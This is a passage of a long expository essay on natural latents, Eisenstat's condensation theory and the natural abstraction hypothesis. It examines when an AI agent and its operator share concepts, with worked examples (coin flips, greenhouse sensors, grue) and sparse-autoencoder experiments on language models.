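For the "only if" part, Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of any variable Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since it satisfies mediation trivially: once you know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so it must also be a function of X₂. That is redundancy, and since Alice's variable already satisfies mediation, it is a natural latent. The same argument works with errors. If Alice wants at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty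 whatever Bob does, her redundancy error can't exceed 0.01 bits.

Suppose Alice's latent variable is a complete record of both batches of coin flips. It satisfies mediation, but Bob can't reconstruct it if he remembers only the first batch. He could reconstruct her variable if it were the identity of the coin instead. The theorem still needs Alice's variable to satisfy mediation, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which anyone can express but which explains nothing.

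Translating a single concept requires weaker conditions. Alice's concept is a function of Bob's variables if redundancy holds on her side and mediation holds on his, so an operator's concept doesn't have to explain the whole connection between the observables.

This gives a partial answer for the greenhouse agent that replaces its thousand cubes with patterns of air circulation. No single pattern corresponds to "the air temperature". But the patterns together determine the operator's air temperature if the operator and the agent predict the same readings for two thermometers, either reading is enough to tell the air temperature, and the patterns account for the whole connection between the readings. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to science. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, a new theory that fully explains how those parts are connected must be able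 to express the old theory's natural latents. Pärnpuu followed Feyerabend in denying any logical relation between Newton's concepts and Einstein's, but on this view there would be one, at least for the natural latents over things that both theories predict alike.

In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell had a weaker guarantee because they used a looser kind of natural latent that can contain random noise. The looser definition requires only that X₂ add nothing to what X₁ reveals about the latent variable, and the other way round, so neither has to reveal its value. Suppose that cold weather fogs your mirror and gives you goose pimples at exactly the same temperatures. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature. You still don't know the temperature, but it can be a natural latent under the looser definition. Bob could then make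 a random guess at Alice's variable with the right probabilities, but he couldn't work out its value.

Noisy natural latents are easier to look for in data, so it would help if each one guaranteed that a noise-free one exists. In the example, the noise-free one would be whether the day is cold enough to fog the mirror. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) contained a proof of this, with an error at most nine times as large (∃ means "there exists"). Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof that its authors couldn't repair. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with help from language models. It is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In this proof the noise-free variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one, and others soon reduced the factor to 96. Numerical experiments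 suggest that the true factor is about 2. With a factor of 96, the noisy version's total error must be about 0.001 bits or less to guarantee a noise-free version with an error below 0.1 bits.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias, the probability that it lands heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and computes the median of the results, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

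Here Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the majority side in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so e_med is 0. Redundancy holds only approximately, because Carol can read the majority off the first batch with certainty but has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left when she infers it from the second. Wentworth and Lorell get this figure by summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of the numbers of heads in the two batches. A rough check supports it. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so only coins with a bias between roughly 0.47 and 0.53 leave much doubt about the majority. These are about 6% of all coins, and the doubt about each is at most 1 bit, so the average should be at most about 0.06 bits.

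The theorem implies that someone who knows the exact bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error here, so a more careful calculation, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is lower than that.

 

A direct calculation puts it at about 0.04 bits.

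These figures are averages over coins. The uncertainty is practically zero for a coin with a bias of 0.9 but almost a full bit for a nearly fair coin, and a yes-or-no task boundary would be similarly uncertain near its edge. Finer concepts have more edges. If Carol sorted the results into ten equal ranges instead of two, there would be nine edges, and the same kind of calculation gives a redundancy error of about 0.44 bits (this figure is not in the paper).

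The choice of observables also matters here. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell could treat 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate observables, but their error bound grows with the number of observables. Treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂ works much better, because each half gives a good estimate of the bias.

### Temperature and slow variables

The standard physical example is temperature. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, let the observables be the detailed states of two chunks of the gas, each much larger than a molecule and some distance apart. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so redundancy holds. Molecular collisions are chaotic and quickly scramble any other connection between the chunks, so mediation holds. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks.

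Two cylinders of gas connected by a movable piston settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures. Pressure is the natural latent between the cylinders, while the chunks of gas within each cylinder also share a temperature. If the gas freezes, the chunks also share the position and orientation of the solid block, which you can work out from any piece of it. The natural latents can therefore change because the world has changed, even if the agent has learned nothing new about physics.

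Slow variables work in a similar way over time. A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, that component is a natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end. For example, if you see a fly in one of two rooms with the door between them closed, you know which room it will be in after an hour, but nothing about where in the room. The room is a natural latent between the fly's position now and its position in an hour, but only if the door stays closed.

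In the exact case, a natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Many systems don't meet this condition even approximately. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent, because a single flip gives only its own outcome, which the other flips don't reveal.

Everyday objects can fail the redundancy condition too, at least if you divide them too finely, because you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog. Wentworth has acknowledged that requiring redundancy across every part is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring that you can recognize the dog from most small samples of its atoms seems closer to right, but the obvious way to formalize this fails, because one can construct artificial systems in which every small sample of parts contains the information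 but no single part does.

### What the guarantee depends on

The 2025 paper deals with the complaint about infinite limits by expressing every error as a finite number of bits, and it contains full proofs. It doesn't show that natural latents are common or have few dimensions. Some of Chan, Lang and Jenner's other points are now explicit assumptions.

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly in their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how the guarantee can fail when they don't. A channel takes in a random million-bit message (X₁) and outputs a million bits (X₂). Alice expects the output to be a perfect copy, except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the channel is broken and the output is random. Bob expects random output, except for a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of a perfect copy. For Alice, the whole message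 is a natural latent. For Bob, the input and output are almost certainly unrelated, so an empty variable is a natural latent. Both variables meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, and Alice's and Bob's predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, yet the variables differ by a million bits.

One reader replied that this is how it should be, because Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and a single short research paper can rightly change how scientists think about a whole field. That seems correct, but it also means that an agent could swap one natural latent for a completely different one after learning very little. As a partial remedy, the post constructs the variables by redrawing each observable given the others. Alice's and Bob's variables still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the message differs by only about 100 bits. A later addition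 to the post proves a general bound of this kind, though it weakens as the number of observables grows.

The assumption of exact agreement fails when an agent predicts the greenhouse better than its operator does. The theorem allows disagreement about other observables, so the operator could apply it only to things both predict equally well, such as tomorrow's thermometer readings in settled weather. That may leave out the unusual situations where a boundary matters most.

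Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of two particles on a line that are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right of it. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. This description contains the same information, but the side is no longer redundant because it can't be worked out from the distance alone. Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division into local patches of space and time, and that a learner has no reason to use variables that mix up the states of distant patches. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass is such a variable and is perfectly reasonable to use. For the greenhouse, the assumption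 of a shared division looks fairly mild, since two thermometers are separate devices however the agent thinks about the air between them.

Bob's latent variables must account for the whole connection between the observables. If his model lets one thermometer reading influence the other directly, the theorem guarantees nothing about those variables.

Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Chan, Lang and Jenner compared the problem to encryption, where a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who can't unscramble it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to build a nearly optimal natural latent by redrawing each observable, but the method requires the full probability distribution over the observables, which nobody has for a realistic environment. Wentworth and Lorell say that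 agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

If the operator already knows how to read the concept off X₁, they can take a shortcut by fixing a value of the agent's latent variable, having the agent's model predict X₁ from it, and reading the concept off the prediction. Because the agent's variable determines the concept, nearly every prediction from that value should give the same answer. The operator still needs to know which of the agent's internal variables to fix, and a world model contains a great many, over overlapping sets of observables. The theorem covers one latent variable and one pair of observables at a time, whereas Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation compares whole sets of concepts.

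## When do two agents agree on a whole system of concepts?

A task boundary needs many concepts, and each one has to be about some things and not others. Suppose four sensor boxes, two in a greenhouse and two in a neighbour's shed, each measure light and air temperature. Passing clouds change the light at all four boxes. The greenhouse heater sets the temperature at the two boxes there, and a separate heater in the shed sets it at the other two.

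No natural latent exists over all four boxes. To satisfy mediation, it would have to include both temperatures, because each one connects a pair of boxes. Redundancy would then require that you could work out the greenhouse temperature from a box in the shed. The two greenhouse boxes do have a natural latent, but it consists of the cloud cover and the greenhouse temperature together. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would ensure that the operator and the agent agree on this combination, but it wouldn't determine how either of them divides it into separate concepts.

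Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives every concept a scope, the set of observables it carries information about. Cloud cover has all four boxes in its scope, the greenhouse temperature has two, and a fault in one thermometer has only that thermometer's box. The theory sets out when two agents who describe the same observables will have roughly the same information at the same scopes.

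### The cost of answering a question

*Condensation* (2025), a review by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, tag each notebook with the questions it bears on, and fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If one notebook contained everything, the clerks would have to fetch all of it even for a small question. If each answer had its own notebook, a visitor who asked about fluid mechanics and population dynamics would get the same chapter on differential equations twice. The clerks would fetch less text if that chapter had its own notebook, tagged with both subjects.

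In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, the tags are scopes and the amount of text is entropy. Let Λ_S be the concept with scope S, which may be empty. The concepts must obey one rule: you can rebuild every observable from the concepts that have it in their scope. A question Q is a set of observables that someone wants to know. To answer it, you read every concept whose scope overlaps Q, and the cost is what Eisenstat calls the conditioned score:

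χ(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all concepts with wider scopes), summed over every S that overlaps Q

A scope is wider than S if it contains all of S and something more. Whenever you need a narrow concept, you will have read the wider ones too, so it adds to the score only the information they don't already give. The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answer, because what you read is enough to work out the answer.

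A small example shows what scores well. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table gives how many bits it takes to answer some questions under four ways of organizing the words.

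| Question | Entropy of the answer | Each word at its own scope | Topic at {1, 2, 3} | Topic at {2, 3} | Everything at {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

If you store each word whole, you read 4 bits to answer a question about words 1 and 2, because you read the topic twice. If you store the topic once, as a concept about all three words, you read 3 bits, which is the entropy of the answer. In the fifth column, the topic is a concept about words 2 and 3 only. The rebuilding rule then forces the concept for word 1 to contain the topic as well, so the same question takes 4 bits again. The last column is like a compressed file, which takes up as little space as possible, but you have to unpack all of it to read one word. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation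 and relevance* (2026), uses the term "local relevance" for the opposite property, where small parts of the information are enough to answer typical questions.

### Perfect condensation

A condensation is perfect if the score equals the entropy of the answer for every question. Any excess comes from reading something that the answer doesn't reveal, or from concepts overlapping in ways that the wider concepts don't account for.

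Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper turns this into two conditions that any set of concepts obeying the rebuilding rule must meet. First, you can work out each concept from any single observable in its scope. Second, given the wider concepts, each concept is independent of all the others except the narrower ones within its scope. The four sensor boxes nearly meet both conditions. Any box reveals the cloud cover, either greenhouse box reveals the greenhouse temperature, and the two heaters run independently.

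Some systems have no perfect condensation. One example is a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, which is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, any two of the three (the lamp and the two switches) are independent, so you can't work out anything about one from another alone. No concept can therefore have more than one of them in its scope. If you store all three separately, a question about all of them takes 3 bits to answer, although two of them determine the third and the entropy is only 2 bits. Demski traces such failures to interaction information, which can be negative. In ordinary information theory, the shortest descriptions can always come very close to the entropy, so condensation is a less exact tool.

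### Agreement at a scope and above

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any scope S, take all of Alice's concepts with that scope or a wider one, and take the same bundle from Bob. The exact agreement theorem is that each bundle determines the other:

H(Alice's bundle | Bob's bundle) = H(Bob's bundle | Alice's bundle) = 0

The theorem covers bundles because single concepts can differ between agents. Suppose Alice and Bob both file the topic at {1, 2, 3}. For word 1, Alice's concept separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", whereas Bob's separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Both have perfect scores, but Alice's concept alone gives no information about Bob's, which remains uncertain by a full bit. Given the topic, you can work out either concept from the other. In the greenhouse, one agent might store the air temperature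 and another might store how far it is from the usual temperature for that much cloud. The operator's "air temperature" would then correspond to a combination of the second agent's concepts, and a boundary that referred to only one of them would be about the wrong quantity.

The proof repeats the argument from natural latents that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Any observable in S determines Alice's bundle, and Bob's concepts about an observable are enough to reconstruct that observable. So Bob's concepts about the first observable in S determine Alice's bundle, and so do his concepts about the second. These two groups of concepts are independent given the concepts they share, which are those about both observables. The shared concepts are therefore a mediator, so they determine Alice's bundle. Adding a third observable narrows the shared concepts to those about all three.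 After every observable in S has been added, only Bob's concepts with scope S or wider are left.

Natural latents are a special case. If Λ is a natural latent over some observables, you can file it at the scope that covers them all and file each observable at its own scope. For any question, the score then exceeds the ideal by at most e_med + e_red. For the coin from the bag, this filing is nearly perfect over two batches of ten flips but not over two single flips. No scope is wider than the one that covers everything, so the bundle there is just Λ, and the agreement theorem reduces to the one for natural latents.

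You can also get natural latents from a perfect condensation. The bundle at scope S is a natural latent over the observables in S if every concept about at least two of them is about all of them. This is why the two greenhouse boxes have a natural latent and the four boxes together don't. You can still collect the concepts that are about more than one of the four boxes, which are the cloud cover and both temperatures. Given these, the boxes are independent, and you can work them out from any three boxes, but not from any single box.

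### When the condensation is only approximate

Small errors accumulate in the proof. Suppose both scores are within ε bits of the ideal for every question. Each observable in S contributes an error of up to ε, and so does each step that narrows the common part, so for a scope of k observables

H(Alice's bundle | Bob's bundle) ≤ (2k − 1)ε

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.03 bits for two observables but almost 20 bits for a thousand, which is useless for a concept such as "greenhouse" that shows up in thousands of observations. Eisenstat's general result, the objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 of the paper), is more flexible. It allows large groups of observables in place of single ones, which reduces the number of steps. It also allows Alice's concepts to be compared with a somewhat larger set of Bob's, to include information that has ended up in neighbouring concepts.

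In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a condition, almost perfect condensation, under which the theorem gives good bounds. The number of concepts must be limited. Given the wider concepts, you must be able to work out each concept from any large enough part of the observables in its scope. The concepts must also be nearly independent apart from what they have in common. In his example, the concepts are the biases of a set of dice. Each observable is the sum of two rolls of different dice, so you can learn little about either die from one observable, but you can work out the biases from enough of them. An ordinary score close to the ideal implies the last two requirements. The reverse doesn't hold, because a question about a single roll would require you to read the die's full bias.

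How closely two such sets of concepts match also depends on how much the scopes within each set differ. Eisenstat calls a condensation well-separated if any two scopes differ by more than a fixed number of observables (apart from scopes with a single member). If both agents' condensations are almost perfect and well-separated, their concepts should match one to one. If only one is well-separated, each of its concepts should match a group of the other agent's. If neither is, a few of one agent's concepts should determine each of the other's. He stated these consequences informally. In a September talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presented a proof that two such models approximately correspond under "some natural information-theoretic hypotheses".

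Concepts of similar size are a problem for this approach. In Eisenstat's example of a visual scene, one concept describes the rough position of a tree and another the shape of a branch. You can work out the tree's position without looking at the branch if the branch is much smaller than the tree. But the two concepts are hard to keep apart if the branch makes up a large part of the tree, because you then need to look at the branch to work out the tree's position. The same might be true of a greenhouse and a large extension.

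Something similar happens when the world has no natural dividing points. A random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step, is an example. Suppose one agent remembers the height at the halfway point, then at the middle of each half, and so on, while another does the same with slightly different cut points. Both ways of organizing the path are reasonable, and a few of one agent's heights nearly determine each of the other's, but no height corresponds to exactly one other. If an operator drew a boundary at one of their own cut points, the agent would have no concept that matched it exactly.

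Demski has broader reservations about the theory, which ignores how much computation it takes to use a concept. A concept can therefore have a perfect score even if using it is impractical. The theory also assumes that questions come in groups and that answering them means reading everything with a matching tag. Demski finds this assumption artificial and hard to justify except by the results. Without it, one could compress the answer to each question separately.

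### Trying the score on language models

The theory describes good concepts but includes no method for finding them. In 2026 a researcher worked out a rough way to compute the score for language models, starting with a tiny model trained on the three-word example. A weighted sum of the model's internal activations recovered the topic with perfect accuracy, so the model had learned the right concept, but two ways of measuring its scope gave different results. Measuring which words the topic carries information about gives all three. Deleting the topic and checking which of the model's predictions get worse gives only words 2 and 3, the misfiled version from the table, because the model has to predict the first word before it has any evidence of the topic. The theory requires the first method, which finds what a concept is about, while deletion finds what the concept does in the model.

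The larger tests used 50,000 short sequences from each dataset and compared three ways of extracting features from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns many features, only a few of which are active for any input. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. The researcher turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept by setting a threshold, and defined the concept's scope as the positions in the sequence that it carried information about. The researcher then measured how many bits the best features saved compared with storing every position separately.

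The first dataset was artificial, with eight positions and seven hidden yes-or-no concepts: one about all eight positions, two about four positions each, and four about neighbouring pairs. Each concept was true 15% of the time. The autoencoder's features reached 86% of the ideal score, and the threshold that gave the best score made each feature active 15% of the time, although the procedure was not given that figure. On the openings of simple children's stories, the autoencoder again did better than principal components, which did better than random directions, but the gaps were smaller. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it carried information about all eight positions.

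Principal components clearly outscored the autoencoder on a third task. The input was five random words from a pool of 50, followed by a repeat of the first, and the model had to predict the second word. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, got this right 75% of the time. The relevant concept is which of the 50 words came first. It carries about 5.6 bits, and its scope includes the first and sixth positions. The autoencoder broke this concept into features such as "the first word is gym", each active for about 2% of inputs and so carrying at most 0.14 bits. The principal components were vaguer, but each was active for about 20% of inputs and so could carry up to 0.72 bits. Their advantage shrank with a pool of eight words. The score therefore favoured whichever method assumed the right shape of concept, and it penalized the autoencoder for splitting one concept into many with the same scope.

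On random stretches of web text, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing each position separately. Ordinary text may still contain shared concepts, but positions are probably the wrong observables for it. The third word in a random stretch, for example, has no fixed role. The size of the savings depended on how the researcher weighted the different questions, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same when other settings changed.

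These tests compared ways of extracting concepts but did not test the agreement theorem. The researcher suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts agree at each scope. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained such autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and found that they shared only 30% of their features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows single concepts to differ as long as the bundles agree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unmatched features tend to lie in the same few combinations of directions from one run to the next, as they might if the autoencoders captured the same information but divided it differently. Testing the theorem would also require working out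 the features' scopes and checking that both sets score well.

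## Are shared concepts features of the world or of the observers?

The agreement theorems cover agents that describe the same observables and make the same predictions about them. They don't explain why a person and an AI agent would meet these conditions. The world may be structured so that anyone who models it well ends up with a concept like "greenhouse". Or observers may share the concept only because they have similar senses, goals and training, in which case an agent very unlike a human might not have it.

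### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this question with an invented word, "grue". It applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue. Goodman argued that the date in its definition doesn't make "grue" more artificial than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

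A task boundary has the same problem. Suppose an agent's concept covers the greenhouse until 1 January and the neighbour's shed from then on. Nothing that happens before 1 January would show that the agent's concept differs from the operator's.

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) compare several answers in *Conceptual spaces*. Quine held in 1969 that natural kinds and similarity are variants of the same notion, since the members of a kind belong together because they are similar in relevant respects. He didn't find a satisfying analysis of either. David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others and denied that human psychology could make them so.

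Peter Gärdenfors locates naturalness partly in the mind. He treats concepts as regions of a space in which similar things lie close together, and his main test of a natural concept is that its region is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its points. Green passes in the space of hue, saturation and brightness, which researchers can build from people's judgements of similarity. Grue fails once time is added as a dimension, because its region shifts from green to blue at t and so isn't convex. Scholz and Vosgerau object that this account describes how minds economize and can't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. Gärdenfors had already noticed the risk that someone could choose a space in which their favourite concept counts as natural.

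The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer to Lewis's view, because it attributes shared concepts to the world. But it doesn't solve the grue problem. An agent that expects emeralds to be blue after t makes different predictions from ours, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that uses the word "grue" but expects what we expect can work out "green" from "grue" and the date an emerald was examined. The theorem therefore allows for different vocabularies, but it assumes that the two agents already generalize from the past in the same way.

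### One board, two goals

A critic of the hypothesis used a small game to argue that concepts depend on the observer. The board has 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, and an agent can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. Agent A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the 4-by-4 square in the middle. Both agents have the same view, controls and memory limit. A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "rim" and "middle". An agent with enough memory needs none of these concepts, because it can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels.

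The general argument is that a concept is a summary. An agent's senses determine what it can summarize, so one with only a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Its goals determine which predictions the summary has to support, and its computing power determines whether it needs a summary at all. The critic concluded that agents converge on the same concepts only if they have similar senses, goals and computing power, which comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

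One commenter replied that if both agents play on the same board, A has to learn about the rim and the middle to predict what B will do. One agent's goal thus becomes a fact about the world for the other. For example, suppose you find a finished board and know only that either A or B played on it alone, with equal probability. The two winning patterns differ in 18 of the 36 pixels, and you can identify the player from any one of these. Once you know the player, you know the whole board. "Who played" is therefore a natural latent between the left and right halves of the board, and anyone who wants to predict the board has a reason to learn both patterns. Similarly, an agent that works among people has a reason to learn their concepts, even those that are useless for its own task.

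The critic had anticipated part of this with the example of honeybees. People can learn how a bee's dance directs other bees to flowers, but only those who care about bees do so, and learning it took years of study.

Wentworth replies to such cases that capable agents can pick up concepts when they need them. He compares their situation to a game in which players find out how to win only late in the game. Until then, players benefit from gathering resources, information and general-purpose tools, and so from learning concepts that would help with many different goals. A narrow agent may use only some of the available concepts. An agent could also avoid them, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this might take exponentially more computation.

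So the hypothesis is more about which concepts a capable agent can easily learn than which ones it uses at a given moment. This weaker claim would be useful to an operator, who could explain "greenhouse" to an agent that had never needed the concept. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent had the concept beforehand.

### The gas and the physicist's choices

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth calls his main approach "territory-first", because he looks for the source of good concepts in physical systems before he looks at minds. His example is again a gas, whose chaotic collisions soon leave an observer with only the quantities that don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. He argues that this is true whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

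A rough calculation suggests that a better observer would gain little. In air, a molecule collides about every tenth of a nanosecond, and each collision multiplies a small error in its path by roughly a hundred. An error of 10⁻³⁰ metres, far smaller than anyone can measure, would grow to about the size of a molecule after ten collisions, or about a nanosecond.

In a discussion with another researcher, Wentworth argued that even if an observer cares about only one molecule, the usual summary is still the best guide to where that molecule will be later. If the observer cares about a very fine detail of the molecule's position, no summary helps, because nothing the observer can measure predicts that detail. An observer's interests can lead it to discard information but can't add to what it observes. Wentworth did accept that an observer with different sensors might start from different information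 and end up with different summaries.

In 2026 a critic with a background in physics argued that even the gas involves human choices. To calculate entropy, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so they have to divide them into cells first, and nothing in the theory fixes the cells. This objection seems weaker than it looks for temperature, which depends on how fast the entropy S grows with the energy E:

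1/T = ∂S/∂E

If you halve the size of the cells for each of N molecules, the entropy rises by N k ln 2 (k is Boltzmann's constant). The rise is the same at every energy, so the temperature doesn't change. More unusual cells could define other quantities, but collisions would soon make most of these useless for prediction.

The critic also pointed out that the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. To explain why gases settle down in only one direction of time, physicists assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. But this is an assumption about the world, which an operator and an agent share. The critic further noted that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since both a gas of molecules and a gas of light can have a temperature. But mediation and redundancy don't require such a basis.

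The critic's argument about scale is harder to answer. Physics consists of theories that work at different scales, and the transitions between them are often not smooth. For example, a theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together. A wave theory predicts fine fringes there, and physicists need further concepts to describe them. If the theories don't merge into a single picture, an agent that learned about the world at a very different scale might have concepts that predict well but don't match ours. The gas example doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one kind of system at one scale.

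### Does the choice of observables bring the observer back?

Defenders of shared concepts can grant that observers differ and still argue that the theorems fix the concept once the observables are chosen, so two agents with the same observables get the same concept. For example, the natural latent of the two greenhouse boxes is the cloud cover together with the greenhouse temperature, but for an agent that has only the boxes' light sensors, it is the cloud cover alone.

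The agents don't need identical sensors for this result to hold. Suppose the operator reads two thermometers to the nearest degree, while the agent reads them to the nearest hundredth. The agent may notice air currents that the operator misses, and may need several variables to explain how its readings are related. Given those variables, the agent's two readings are independent. The rounded readings are then independent too, because each is a function of only one of the precise readings, so mediation also holds for the operator's observables. If the operator and the agent agree in their predictions of the rounded readings, and either rounded reading is enough to determine the operator's "air temperature", then the agent's variables determine it too.

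The same reasoning covers any agent that observes more than the operator does, as long as each of the operator's observables is a function of a separate part of what the agent observes. An agent with a colour camera can therefore express concepts that someone formed from black-and-white pictures, but an agent with a black-and-white camera may not be able to express concepts formed from colour pictures. A simple agent with too few instruments is more of a worry here than a superintelligence with much better ones. The greenhouse agent has no sensors in the street, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its concept of what happens there.

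Shared concepts can also depend on the agent's goals. The theorem assumes that the agent's variables account for the connection between the observables, but an agent may not model observables that make no difference to its goal. Agent A, alone on its board, has no reason to explain anything about the rim. The operator can reduce the dependence on the observer by deciding which observables matter and checking that the agent predicts them well. This still relies on a human choice at the start, but the choice is explicit.

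### Learning from human photographs and texts

The critic with the background in physics also offered a simpler explanation for any similarity between AI systems' concepts, which is that most of the systems learn from the same source. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, people decide what is worth photographing, and people write about what interests them. A vision model and a language model may both have a concept of a car because people photograph cars and write about them. Combining every available dataset would not remove the human influence, since people also designed the telescopes and medical scanners that produce some of the data. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on data about galaxies might settle on concepts with no human counterpart.

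This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it leaves open why people have these concepts. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) discusses why a water bottle seems like a thing while its left half seems less like one. Human culture alone can't be the reason. Picking up the left half also moves the right half, so anyone who predicts how bottles move has a reason to treat a bottle as a unit. Photographs taken by people convey such facts about the world along with human interests.

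One commenter described experiments that don't fit either side neatly. A network learned concepts that carried over to new texts, including novels it had never seen, only when it had too much training text to memorize. So similar data and design don't guarantee similar concepts, and how much a system has to compress its data also matters. The same kind of training worked on gene-expression data, which has no human author. This suggests that the method picks up more than writers' habits, but it doesn't show that a network trained on gene-expression data and one trained on novels share any concepts.

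### How many concepts are like energy?

Another AI safety researcher, who reviewed Wentworth's work after long discussions with him, had earlier pursued the same hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" are to some extent like the energy of a gas. If so, there would be a wide gap between ordinary good prediction, which relies on such concepts, and perfect simulation, which even a superintelligence could not achieve.

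The reviewer praised Wentworth's intuitions but thought he had oversold the mathematics. The theorem they discussed concerned what survives when you redraw variables one at a time, and it held only for infinitely many variables. The reviewer found a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones, and complained that the theorem did not apply to windows because there are only finitely many of them. Defining a window by whatever you could infer about it from other windows also looked circular.

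The reviewer also objected that Wentworth's mathematics assumes short summaries of data exist without explaining why they so often do. The mathematics concerns hidden quantities that make distant parts of a system independent once they are known, such as the mean and spread of people's heights in a survey. If a short summary of the data contains everything the data reveal about such a quantity, a known theorem tightly constrains the form of the probabilities. Wentworth agreed that the missing explanation was a "great big gap", and later said that he had at the time overestimated how widely his mathematics applied. Another researcher who often talked to him defended him, saying he had always presented the mathematics as provisional.

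The reviewer thought Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* was a better critique overall. The finite errors in the 2025 theorem resolve the complaint about infinity, but the complaint about summaries partly remains. Anyone can check whether a particular concept meets the redundancy condition, but the theorem doesn't explain why concepts should often meet it.

Wentworth thinks this is often true because, as he argues in his slides on the *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, science could not work as it does unless short summaries of distant things were common. This is a good argument, but scientists may also favour questions that have short answers. A commenter under *The Plan* gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98 °C. Nobody has a simple explanation for why it isn't −96 °C, so textbooks don't offer one, and people rely on experiments or molecular simulations.

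The reviewer expected that a definition loose enough to cover windows would include a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. The concepts would then be real features of the world, though their selection would depend on the observer. This position seems the most plausible, and it fits what Wentworth says about narrow agents.

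### What a matching representation stands for

Matching internal structures in two systems don't prove that those structures are about the same thing. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Their evidence comes from comparing which inputs different networks represent as similar.

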